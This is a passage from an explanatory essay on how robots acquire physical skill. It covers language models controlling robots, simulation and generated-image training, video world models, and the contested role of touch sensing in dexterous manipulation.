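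This objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines can't acquire tacit skill in principle. It doesn't answer the information argument, because a machine that can learn to recognize chairs without an explanation still needs pictures of them. Developers could get those pictures because people had photographed chairs for their own reasons. Programmers similarly leave records of their skill when they publish code and then correct it, even if they never describe how they found the mistakes. Other skills leave much less behind. The physicists who greased threads for the sapphire experiment left a few notebook entries and a recommendation of pork fat, and even a perfect learner couldn't work out the right amount of grease from those records.

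The same note makes a stronger claim on Hayek's behalf, that some economic knowledge doesn't exist until people act with something at stake. A customer may not know what she would pay for a house until she has to bid for it. If so, neither a generator nor a sensor could supply the answer beforehand. This seems plausible for prices and business decisions, but it doesn't apply to a sticky feed, which exists whether or not anyone has noticed it.

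Some local knowledge is already stored on computers but isn't in any training set. Upadhyaya's *Agents Cross the Hayekian Frontier* describes AI agents that learn how a particular person or company works by reading their files. An agent might notice, for example, that everyone's meeting notes follow an undocumented format. The essay describes commercial products and gives no measurements, so it isn't evidence of how well the agents learn. But its reasoning is consistent with the inequality, because an agent that reads a company's files gains new data about that company, and it doesn't need a robot body to do so.

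### What current models can do

If ordinary training data contains many traces of physical skill, a general-purpose language model should be able to control a robot to some extent. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this in simulation. Each model controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

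OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every episode of three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at household chores. Together they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

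These results suggest that a model can have useful physical skill without a large dataset of robot movements. They don't show how much of the skill came from earlier training, because the models also learned from their five practice episodes. The models' original training data may also have included recordings of robots. Because the rooms changed, the models couldn't have memorised where the dishwasher was and had to get such local facts from the robot's camera.

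Astra has also done well on physical robots. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports tests by the robotics company XDOF in which models controlled a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on its index of robot control, above every system designed specifically for robots, but says most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

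How well a model can control a robot depends heavily on how developers connect the two. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. In the supervised setup, some of the skill belongs to the controller, and its developers needed data to train it.

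Language models are less reliable at seeing than at reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related questions, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

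Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which doesn't mean that models got 73% of the visual questions wrong. The researchers also built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so it is harder for models than a random set of easy questions. But they found that longer reasoning helped models far less with pictures than with text.

The picture of the mugs contains the answer, so the models are failing to extract information they have been given. A model may lose the faint steam when it first converts the picture into numbers. If so, the data processing inequality applies inside the model, and no later reasoning can bring the steam back. Kelly and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't establish it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, warns that accuracy alone doesn't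 reveal the cause of an error. The best model got only 65.6% right, even with three tries at each question. A robot could therefore photograph all 20 machines in the workshop, capture a visible sign of every quirk, and still get several quirks wrong.

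## How far can simulators and learned world models stand in for physical experience?

A robot that practises on invented machines learns useful tests only if those machines behave like real ones. Roboticists know a good deal about when simulated practice is close enough, because they have spent years moving policies from simulators to physical robots. This transfer works very well for walking, but the record is mixed for handling objects, mainly because contact, friction and softness are hard to simulate.

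Simulated practice is cheap. Liu's *The Value of Data in Embodied Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate that an hour of sensor data from an autonomous vehicle costs $180 to record and $2.20 to simulate. A legged robot that is still learning to walk has an even better reason to start in a simulator, because it would fall often enough on real rocks to damage itself.

### Teaching a robot dog to walk

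In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) taught a 12-kilogram four-legged robot to cross rough ground without a camera. They loaded the manufacturer's description of the robot's body into a physics simulator and generated uneven terrain. The policy received the joints' positions and speeds, the body's tilt and which feet were touching the ground. It chose target positions for the robot's 12 motors 100 times a second.

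The policy learned by reinforcement learning. It tried movements, and a training program adjusted it towards the ones that scored well. It earned points for moving forward and lost them for wasted effort, jerky motion, hard footfalls and slipping. The robot learned to stand still when the full penalties applied from the start, so the researchers began with tiny penalties and raised them gradually. Training took about 24 hours on a desktop computer and covered 1.2 billion time steps. At 100 time steps a second, that is about 139 days of nonstop walking.

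The researchers did not know how slippery a real path would be or how much the robot would carry, so they varied both in simulation. Friction ranged from 0.05, which is slicker than most ice, to 4.5, and the load ranged from nothing to 6 kilograms. They also varied motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal. This technique is called domain randomisation, and it aims to cover enough variation that real conditions fall within the range used in training. For robots with cameras, engineers vary colours, textures and lighting in the same way. However, a policy trained to handle such a wide range of conditions tends to be overcautious, and may cross dry concrete as carefully as wet tile.

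Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem with online adaptation, in which the robot works out the current conditions as it goes. They first gave the policy a summary of those conditions:

z = μ(e)

a = π(x, a′, z)

Here e is a list of 17 numbers describing the load, the motors, the friction and the height of the ground. A small network, μ, compresses them into eight numbers, z. The policy, π, then chooses the next action a from the robot's current state x, its previous action a′ and z.

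The simulator knows e exactly, but on a real path nobody can supply it. The researchers therefore trained another network, φ, to estimate the summary from the robot's own recent motion:

ẑ = φ(states and actions over the last half second)

This is possible because joints never move exactly as commanded, and the size of the error depends on the load and the ground. The training was also done entirely in the simulator, where the researchers could compare each estimate with the right answer.

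In simulated tests under changing conditions, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with adaptation and 52.1% with it switched off. The success rate was 62.4% for a policy trained with domain randomisation alone and 76.2% for one given the true conditions. The physical robot then walked on sand, on mud and through tall grass without a failure. It got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials and across piles of cement and pebbles in 80%, although its training had included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. With its feet wrapped in plastic, it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. There were few trials of each kind, but luck is unlikely to explain these results across such varied terrain.

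The robot learned the general skill of walking on slippery ground from a simulator that its builders had not calibrated against the real robot or any real ground. It learned the local fact that this oily sheet was slippery from its own joints, a fraction of a second after its feet began to slide.

### Generated scenery

In *Learning Visual Parkour from Generated Images*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot dog fitted with a cheap colour camera to climb stairs, get over hurdles and chase a football or a traffic cone. Simulators calculate the shape of a staircase easily, but their images of it are usually plain, so the researchers' system, LucidSim, uses an image generator to redraw them.

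For each task, ChatGPT wrote about a thousand descriptions of scenes with different weather, lighting and locations. The simulator supplied outlines of the objects and a depth map, which gives the distance to every point in view. The image generator then produced a picture that matched the description and kept to that geometry. Finally, a program turned each picture into a short video by shifting its pixels to match the robot's movement.

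Yu and colleagues compared LucidSim on the physical robot with ordinary domain randomisation, which puts random colours and textures on the same shapes. The LucidSim policy climbed the stairs in all 10 trials, while the randomised policy climbed them in 5. It crossed dark hurdles in 13 of 15 trials against 4, and reached the football in 17 of 20 against 7. A robot with a depth camera did about as well as LucidSim on stairs and hurdles, so the generated scenery made colour vision usable but did not improve the climbing itself.

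For LucidSim's better-known comparison, MIT News' *Can robots learn from machine dreams?* gives a success rate of 15% for robots trained by an "expert teacher" and 88% for robots that collected their own data through LucidSim. The teacher was another policy, which had learned in the simulator with direct access to a map of terrain height. Weber (2025), in *‘Machine Dreams’ Help MIT Engineers Teach Robot Dog New Tricks*, wrongly describes the teachers as "human experts".

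Both groups of robots therefore learned from generated images, but they differed in whose attempts they learned from. In the 15% group, the student learned from recordings of the teacher's runs. In the 88% group, the student also controlled the simulated robot itself, and the teacher marked what it should have done at each moment. Quadrupling the number of the teacher's runs barely helped, probably because a competent teacher rarely gets into the positions a beginner does, and so rarely demonstrates how to get out of them. The result is good evidence that learners need practice on their own mistakes, but not that generated data beats human teaching, because no human taught either group.

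MIT News also describes the training as involving no real-world data, which is true only of what the robot saw. The image generator had learned what brick and grass look like from pictures of the real world, and nobody has a comparable collection of recordings of how hard people grip things.

### Why hands are harder than feet

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, discusses how handling objects differs from walking. A hand often touches an object at many points at once, and objects vary in softness and in how they deform, but most physics simulators are designed for rigid bodies. Touch sensors are slow to simulate in detail, and the small motors in robot fingers have slack in their gears and other quirks that simple models leave out.

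Small errors also do more damage in handling objects than in walking. A robot dog whose foot lands two centimetres off can correct itself at the next step, but a finger that lands two centimetres off may miss a cup or knock it over. Friction makes this worse because a gripped object either holds or slips, so a slightly wrong number in the simulator can reverse the outcome. Cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate because they have no fixed shape, and the simulator has to track many parts that move separately.

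Human demonstrations can make up for some of this. *Physics-Driven Data Generation for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes PhysicsGen, a pipeline that turns a few demonstrations into thousands. To prepare two robot arms to flip a large box, a person wearing a headset turned a small virtual cube with two fingers. Collecting 24 demonstrations took about seven minutes. A program then enlarged the cube into a box and mapped each finger onto an arm.

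When the researchers copied the finger positions from the 24 demonstrations onto two simulated pairs of arms, only 5 demonstrations worked on one pair and 6 on the other. The movements looked plausible but often lost contact with the box. So the researchers used an optimiser to search for similar movements that would bring the box to its target under the simulator's physics, and repeated the search for boxes with different sizes, weights, friction and starting positions. In one case, the optimiser used the second arm to steady a box that the demonstration had turned with only one arm. The researchers then trained policies to imitate the successful results.

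A simulated hand turning a cube succeeded 21% of the time after training on the original demonstrations and 81% after training on the generated ones. Success rose from 56% to 92% for one simulated pair of arms and from 29% to 87.5% for the other. MIT's *Simulation-based pipeline tailors training data for dexterous robots* (2025) reports an improvement of "as much as 30 percent" for the arms, well below the paper's own figures. On a physical pair of arms, success rose from 6 of 23 attempts to 17 of 23 with 500 generated examples. It was 16 of 23 with 1,000 examples, so doubling the generated data brought no further benefit.

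The human demonstrators showed when and where to touch the object, which the optimiser has trouble finding by itself. They never had to explain it, so this is tacit knowledge passed on by demonstration. The pipeline applied this knowledge to many variations, but it still had to come from people. The physical test was also fairly easy, because the box was rigid and the robot got the box's exact position from a motion-capture system. Some of the remaining failures happened because the simulator left out part of the real arms' shape. According to MIT, soft things such as fruit and clay are still not easy to simulate.

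### Using tools

Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) used no demonstrations to train *SimToolReal*, the broadest of the 2026 results. They generated a large variety of crude simulated tools, each made from a handle and a head of random size and density, and trained one policy to pick up any of them and move it through a series of random positions. The policy has a memory of what has just happened in the robot's grip, so it can infer properties that aren't visible, such as weight, much as the robot dog infers friction.

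They then gave a physical five-fingered hand 12 tools it had never handled, including hammers, brushes, spatulas and screwdrivers. For each of 24 tasks, a video of a person showed the path the tool should follow. Over 120 attempts, the hand did well on many tasks and matched specialist policies that were each trained in simulation on a single tool and task. It did better with a 36-gram hammer than with a 331-gram mallet, and better with thick handles than with thin ones. Drops caused 34.5% of failures, and the camera system losing track of the tool caused 43.7%. Better simulated physics alone would not have fixed the tracking failures.

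The score reported by Kedia and colleagues measures how much of the path the tool followed to within two centimetres, not whether the tool did its job. The hand turned its screwdrivers with no screw to resist them. It has learned a difficult skill, but a carpenter would say that the hard part of using a screwdriver starts when it meets the screw. The researchers acknowledge that following the path doesn't guarantee finishing the task, especially where it takes a lot of force, and that their method assumes rigid tools.

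### Measuring the real hand

Engineers can narrow the sim-to-real gap by taking measurements from the robot they plan to use. ByteDance's team did this with a five-fingered hand that had touch sensors but no sensors for joint torque (turning force). They measured on a real motor how electric current relates to joint torque, so that the policy could estimate torque from current. In the simulator, they modelled the motors' limits and the slack in their gears, and varied both during training. The resulting policies gripped objects with a requested force and rotated them in the hand, with no further training on the physical robot. The team believes this is the first time anyone has trained controllable gripping on a many-fingered hand entirely in simulation.

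Calibrating a simulator to the real hardware isn't always enough. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), researchers measured their whole hardware set-up, adjusted the simulator to match and also used domain randomisation. They then tested how well a robot hand could keep turning a cube to new orientations. The best policy, trained only on a model of the hand being tested, averaged 2.0 successful turns in a row over 10 trials, which they report as a significant drop from its performance in simulation. A policy trained on several different hands averaged 1.1, apparently because it had learned only movements that suited all of them. With 10 trials each, the difference could be chance, but it fits the general pattern that fine handling depends on the details of a particular hand.

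The size of the gap also varies by task. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports success rates for the same policies in simulation and on a physical robot. With ordinary domain randomisation, the success rate fell from 93.2% in simulation to 71.5% on the robot for picking up and placing an object, and from 65.3% to 32.1% for rotating an object in the hand. The paper's method, which uses a large pretrained model to guide the randomisation, cut these drops to 4.5 and 10.2 percentage points respectively. The drop was still more than twice as large for rotation, which needs continuous control of contact.

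A simulation can also be built from a single photograph, as in the system that *DEXTERA* (2026) describes. The system reconstructs the objects and their surroundings, and a vision-language model estimates physical properties that the picture doesn't show. Policies trained only in simulation worked to some extent on physical hands, and training on simulated and real data together raised average success from 29.2% to 61.9%. The paper lists imprecise estimates of physical properties among the causes of failure on tasks with several steps. Such imprecision is to be expected, since a photograph of a closed carton gives little indication of whether it is full, while picking it up would show this immediately.

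### World models learned from video

A world model learns what usually happens next instead of relying on hand-written physics. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ropedia W0*, trained one on about 10,000 hours of egocentric video of people and 3,000 hours of robot video. They recorded more than 6,000 of those hours themselves with a four-camera rig. The model receives a starting picture, a written description and the planned movements of the camera and hands, with the hands drawn as moving skeletons. It generates a video of what the camera should see.

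Most of the tests measured how closely the generated video matched a real recording. One standard measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / E)

M is the largest value a pixel can have, and E is the average squared difference between the two pictures' pixels. A higher score is better, and a drop of 10 decibels means the squared error has grown tenfold. On 200 clips of people from datasets the model had not seen, its best version scored 19.8 and the best rival scored 18.7. The researchers also checked whether the camera and hands in the video followed the planned movements, and the model did better than its rivals on that too.

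Accuracy falls as the model builds on its own predictions. In household videos about 32 seconds long, the strongest version's score dropped from 29.3 in the first segment to 12.4 in the last, roughly a fiftyfold increase in squared error. Some of this error is harmless, because a prediction can still be useful if it places a cup slightly too far to the left. But a robot that relied on the prediction for half a minute might plan around objects that were no longer where the model placed them.

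The more useful tests measured whether the predictions helped a robot. Liu and colleagues used the model to predict the results of several plans and another model to score them, then had a physical humanoid carry out the highest-scoring plan. It completed 55% of the task on average, compared with 45% for the best single policy and 26% for a plan picked at random. They also used the model to judge policies without running them. Its scores for three versions of a policy and a human operator had a correlation of 0.996 with the real results, although four points are too few to establish much. A learned model can therefore save some physical trials, particularly in choosing between existing policies.

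It is more doubtful that its videos contain information about forces. Some forces have visible effects, such as a sponge flattening or a mug starting to slip. But a rigid mug looks the same in a gentle grip and a crushing one, so a model trained on pictures cannot learn the difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system of camera paths and skeletons captures motion "but not physical contact or object dynamics". They recorded touch readings from a humanoid's hands for their one-hour test set, but the model predicts only images.

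Other experiments confirm that motion alone is a poor guide to handling objects. When Kedia and colleagues copied a person's finger movements from video onto their robot hand, it failed to grasp a brush at all. *Dex-X* (2026) compared several ways of learning from human videos in simulation. Copying the movements succeeded 5.2% of the time, while a policy that also practised in the simulator, with simulated forces at its fingertips, succeeded 65.9% of the time. Both the practice and the forces contributed to that difference. Because the videos supplied only the movements and the simulator supplied the forces, how well the policy learns how hard to press depends on how accurately the simulator models contact.

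A world model has an advantage over an invented workshop for local facts because it starts from a picture of the actual room. That picture is a new observation, and the model can use anything visible in it to make a prediction, but it has to rely on its training videos for anything hidden. If the predicted robot opens a fridge that was closed in the first picture, the model will fill the shelves with whatever fridges usually contain.

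## Can a robot learn skilled handwork without a sense of touch?

A robot can learn a lot of handwork from cameras alone, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. Touch sensors help most when the fingers or a container hide the point of contact, although robots often make poor use of the readings. Both findings bear on a well-known 2025 argument that robots cannot become dexterous by learning from pictures.

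### Brooks's argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) made this argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He was responding to companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands. In his view, a humanoid makes commercial sense only if it can take over manual jobs as they are, which requires roughly human dexterity.

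The companies hoped that large amounts of data would give robots skilled hands, as they had improved speech recognition, image recognition and language models. Brooks replies that none of these successes started from raw signals, because engineers already knew how to convert each signal into a form that kept the important information. A speech recogniser typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and measures the strength of different frequencies in each. An image recogniser receives pixels in a grid that keeps neighbouring pixels together, and its first layers look for the same patterns across the whole picture, a design inspired by studies of cat and monkey brains. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) that reflects how the token is used.

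Engineers could do this because people had long been storing and transmitting speech, pictures and writing. A telephone engineer knew that a compressed signal held enough information if the listener could understand the words. Nobody has a similar tradition of recording a touch and replaying it for someone else to feel, so Brooks thinks developers don't yet know what to capture.

Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch. He describes a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly failed to get a match out of the box, couldn't pick up one that had fallen on the table, and took four times as long. He also cites a finding that the hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some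 respond to gentle pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also supply information about stretch and force.

Brooks concludes that videos of hands are the wrong data because they leave all of this out. He predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

The match test is weaker evidence about robots than about people. The woman eventually lit the match, using her eyes and whatever feeling remained in the rest of her hand. She had also learned the skill with normal fingertips before suddenly losing feeling in them, whereas a robot that never had touch could learn movements that suit its cameras. Brooks's historical premise isn't conclusive either, since three successes with carefully prepared signals don't prove that a fourth needs the same preparation, and he says only that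 it is likely.

### What demonstrations left out

Benjie Holson, Brooks's colleague at the robotics company Robust.AI, made a more specific criticism in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. The most successful method at the time was learning from demonstration, in which a person teleoperated a robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, then trained a network to imitate the recordings.

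Holson found four faults in these recordings. Operators had no good way to feel the forces at the robot's wrists, so they couldn't demonstrate how hard to push. They could do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. The robot's hands had nothing like the human sense of touch. From videos, he guessed that the robots were precise only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. He acknowledged exceptions to each fault, and suspected that the imprecision came more from teleoperation than from the trained models.

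Robots could fold laundry despite these faults because folding a towel takes little force, the robot can see whether it is holding a corner, and an error of a centimetre hardly matters. Progress in folding therefore didn't mean that robots would soon be good at other chores. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* gives the example of finding one shirt in a packed gym bag, which people can do by feel without taking everything else out.

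### The humanoid Olympics

To push robots beyond these limits, Holson proposed 15 household tasks in five events, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each. The robot had to work autonomously and take no more than ten times as long as Holson did. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest tasks, and thought hanging up a dress shirt might take three to ten years.

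About three months later, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that it had solved most of these tasks. The company had fine-tuned its latest vision-language-action model on each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them.

| Event | Tasks Physical Intelligence solved | Tasks it did not solve or did not report |
|---|---|---|
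| Doors | Going through a self-closing door that opens towards the robot (gold) | Push door with a round knob (bronze), self-closing push door (silver) |
| Laundry | Folding an inside-out T-shirt (bronze), turning a sock inside out (silver) | Hanging a dress shirt (gold) |
| Tools | Cleaning a window (bronze), making a peanut butter sandwich (silver), using a key (gold) | None |
| Fingertips | Using a dog poop bag (silver) | Rolling up matched socks (bronze), peeling an orange without a tool (gold) |
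| Wet work | Wiping a counter (bronze), cleaning peanut butter off its own gripper (silver), washing a greasy pan (gold) | None |

On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Physical Intelligence did not publish a rate for each task, so the robots may have usually failed at some of them. The gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of the dress shirt. The robot peeled an orange, but only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, apparently counting the orange. Other teams completed the round-knob door and sock tasks.

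The task with the key was also easier than the one Holson had set. He wanted someone to drop a bunch of keys into the robot's hand, and the robot to get the right one into the lock without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked up its key from a table. Holson still lists a one-handed version as unclaimed in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, his second and harder round of challenges.

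When Holson visited the company, he learned that the robots had no force sensors, which he had assumed they would need to turn a key and spread peanut butter. He told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, lets a robot judge forces from their effects, such as the rubber on its fingers bending when it grips something or the bread squashing under the knife.

These results are strong evidence against Brooks's claim that visual data alone can't be enough, at least for tasks like these. They don't show that the plan to learn from videos of people would work, because Physical Intelligence's operators controlled the robots remotely, so the recordings contained the robots' own movements as well as pictures. Earlier robot data was also essential. When the company fine-tuned a vision-language model that had not been trained on robot data, the model solved none of the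 tasks and averaged 9% progress. The company's explanation, which is close to Polanyi's, is that nobody posts instructions online for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can really explain it.

The demonstrations are also weak evidence of when such robots will be useful. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make them fail. Several readers complained that the cleaning robots were mostly waving a sponge around, so his second round includes a ketchup spill that the robot must remove completely. Still, Holson cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

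### How touch sensors work

Roboticists can measure touch in several ways. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared six fingertip sensors, priced from $5 to $965 each.

The most expensive touch sensor was a small camera behind a soft membrane. When the finger presses on something, the membrane changes shape, and software converts the camera's picture of it into a map of forces. Some have dots on the membrane that shift when an object drags sideways across it. Camera-based sensors give very detailed readings but tend to be bulky.

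Pressure arrays are thinner and cheaper. They contain a material whose electrical resistance changes when squeezed. A $35 array has 384 sensing points, each two millimetres across, while a $5 sensor gives a single reading for the whole fingertip. Neither measures sideways force, but another $35 sensor does by tracking how small magnets move inside a soft material. A $27 contact microphone picks up the vibrations of a bump or slip, but it can't locate the bump or slip or measure a steady push.

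A force-torque sensor usually sits at the wrist and measures the total push and twist on the hand, but doesn't show which finger they act on. In Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, Xia says these sensors cost thousands of dollars each, compared with about $12 for a camera. Xia, whose company sells robots, thinks developers rely on cameras more because they make data cheap to collect than because anyone is sure they are sufficient.

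Sideways force matters because it determines when an object slips. A gripped object stays still as long as

sideways force ≤ μ × grip force

where μ measures how much friction there is between the surfaces. A sensor that registers only straight pressure gives the grip force, so the robot can't tell how close the object is to slipping. Sideways force also shows how hard a tool is dragging on a surface. In a peeling task, the policy that *Reactive Diffusion Policy* (2025) describes averaged a score of 0.95 out of 1 with full force readings. With only the straight-on force, its score fell to 0.48, barely above the 0.44 of a policy that used no force readings.

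### The same robot with and without touch

Researchers can find out what touch adds by training two policies on the same demonstrations and withholding the touch readings from one. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison at the Toyota Research Institute. The researchers put two pressure arrays on a robot arm's gripper and ran 1,000 trials. On three of the tasks, they also tested with and without the wrist camera. Every policy used two cameras further away. The table gives success rates over 60 trials per condition.

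| Task | Distant cameras only | Plus wrist camera | Plus touch | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Without touch, the wrist camera raised success by 18 to 28 percentage points, which fits Holson's explanation that a robot can see some of the effects of force. Touch helped more, adding 32 to 60 points without a wrist camera and 17 to 22 points with one. When the robot already had touch, adding the wrist camera made no consistent difference, and the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance. Touch made no difference for placing a rigid block, which the cameras could see well. The experiment used one robot and one kind of touch sensor, and the researchers trained each policy only once, so the exact figures may not carry over to other set-ups.

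Many touch sensors have a soft, high-friction surface, so they can change a robot's grip even when their readings aren't used. Zorin and colleagues checked for this by withholding the readings while leaving the sensors in place. In a pick-and-place task, robots with high-friction fingertips succeeded 81% of the time without touch data, compared with 63% for those with slippery fingertips. Someone comparing a bare gripper with one fitted with sensors could easily mistake this advantage for a benefit of sensing.

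In that task, the robot gripped a can that was either empty or weighted with marbles and looked the same either way. Policies without touch tended to settle on an in-between grip, while those with touch learned to grip the light and heavy cans differently. Whether the can was heavy is a local fact that the policies could get from touch but not from the cameras. The contact microphone raised success with the heavy can from 6 in 10 to 10 in 10, but the $965 camera sensor made the robot slightly worse overall. In plug insertion, the contact microphone raised success from 2 in 10 to 7 in 10. The samples are small, but the cheap sensors were competitive with the expensive one.

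### When touch doesn't help

Other tests have been much less encouraging. In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two camera-only policies and two related policies that added touch, with 30 attempts at each task. Touch brought no meaningful improvement on any of the four tasks where they compared the policies, and it sometimes went with worse results. When tightening a screw with an Allen key (a bent hexagonal tool), one camera-only policy succeeded 17 times and the related policy with touch only 3 times. Both threaded a nut onto a screw 14 times, but the one with touch pushed harder than 40 newtons, about the weight of a four-kilogram bag, in 83% of its attempts, against 27% for the other. These comparisons isolate the effect of touch less well than Toyota's because the policies with touch also differed in design and training.

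Xiang and colleagues watched the attempts to look for reasons. Some collisions happened on the back of the robot's finger, which had no sensor. People demonstrating the charger task had felt around for the holes of the socket, but none of the policies learned to do this, even those trained on touch readings. The policies with touch also misread some signals. The Allen key often slipped in the gripper as it turned, and they mistook this slipping for a tight screw and stopped too soon.

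One of the two policies that used touch did much better than the others when the researchers made a change that wasn't visible. All four policies had learned to open a door whose knob needed a 60-degree turn, and the researchers then tested them on identical-looking doors that needed about 72 or 80 degrees. Three policies kept turning the knob by roughly the usual amount, and their success rates fell by half at 72 degrees and to almost zero at 80. One of these three used touch, so having the sensor was not enough. The fourth policy, which could adjust its movements quickly in response to touch, turned the knob further and succeeded 80% of the time at 72 degrees and 53% at 80. None of the four could handle a knob 5 millimetres narrower, because they had never learned to close the gripper further.

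Quick adjustment matters because many robots plan a short series of movements and then carry it out without checking. If a plug catches on the edge of a socket, the robot may finish pushing before it reacts. *TacPAC* (2026) describes a system that predicts what the robot should feel and corrects its movements as it goes. Across five tasks, the system's average success rate was 22% without touch, 37% when it predicted touch but made no corrections, and 64% with both. *Learning to Feel the Future* (2025) also found that prediction helped. Adding touch readings to an existing policy raised its success rate from 34.9% to 47.0%. The paper's own system reached 84.1%, but only 54.7% without its predictions of future touch.

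Results for individual methods warrant caution, because researchers often get better results from their own systems than others do. *OmniVTLA* (2025), which adds touch to a vision-language-action model, reports 83.3% success at inserting a peg, 33 percentage points above its baseline. But *VT-WAM* (2026) tested OmniVTLA on a different set of tasks and reports 33.3% success, slightly below the 36.7% of a model without touch.

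Some robots can get part of the benefit of touch without a touch sensor. *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) describes a system that learns from paired recordings of vision and touch, then predicts from camera images what the robot would feel. Policies that used this predicted touch often recovered much of the benefit of real sensors. By the data processing inequality, the prediction adds no information about the object beyond what is in the images. This is consistent with the paper's explanation that predicting touch brings out information about contact that was already in the images but that policies had trouble using.

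### Recording touch on a large scale

Brooks was right that developers had little touch data to learn from in 2025, but the supply has since grown quickly. The largest dataset published so far appears to be *TacClaw-Infinity*, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026. It has more than 10,000 hours of recordings and a million episodes, covering over 1,000 types of task. Earlier touch datasets made with similar equipment had at most about 10,000 episodes.

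Zhu and colleagues collected the data without robots. They sent 200 handheld grippers, each with cameras and a touch sensor at the fingertips, to more than 50 homes, shops, laboratories and other places. As people did tasks, each gripper recorded its own movements and the contact at its fingertips. This partly fixes the first fault Holson identifies, because a short, rigid mechanism lets the person feel the forces on the gripper's fingertips. In a test, blindfolded people first noticed contact at about 12 grams of force with this gripper, compared with 50 and 204 grams with two other designs.

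Gloves can record touch across the whole hand. *TouchScale* (2026) offers 500 hours of video and touch data from people wearing them. Using all of this data in training instead of a fifth raised a robot's success rate from 30.0% to 57.5%. Large touch datasets may not always be necessary, though. *SimpleTouch* (2026) averaged a 77.5% success rate on six tasks after 50 demonstrations of each. It did not first train its policy on a large collection of touch data, but it did use a network that others had already trained to interpret touch readings.

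Pooling the recordings is difficult because each type of sensor produces different numbers for the same contact. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*, tackled this with 4,983 hours of data from pressure, magnetic and camera-based sensors. About two thirds came from people wearing gloves and the rest from teleoperated robot hands. They first mapped every sensing point onto one standard fingertip:

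p = αq + b

Here q is the point's position on the real sensor, α rescales it, b shifts it, and p is its position on the standard fingertip. They then hid some of the points and trained a network to predict a summary of the hidden readings from the visible ones. Nobody had to label the force or slip in each recording.

The researchers added the trained network to four different robot policies and tested them on 26 real tasks with two-armed robots. Success rates rose by 14 to 26 percentage points, while giving the same policies raw touch readings produced at most about half that gain. This supports Brooks's view that a learner needs touch in a suitable form. It also suggests that developers can create that form much as they did for images and text, by choosing a sensible layout and letting a network learn the rest. The network also worked with a model of sensor that was not used in its training.

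Other experiments show that the right form for touch data depends on the sensor. The Toyota researchers got good results by treating their pressure readings as small pictures and processing them with a network trained on ordinary photographs. When Zorin and colleagues tried image-based methods on a similar pressure array, the success rate for picking up the can fell from 85% to 45–50%.

These datasets mostly cover ordinary tasks such as opening, pouring, wiping and plugging things in. They should help robots with handwork that many people do every day, but less with rare crafts, such as greasing the thread for the sapphire experiment, because somebody has to be there to record them.

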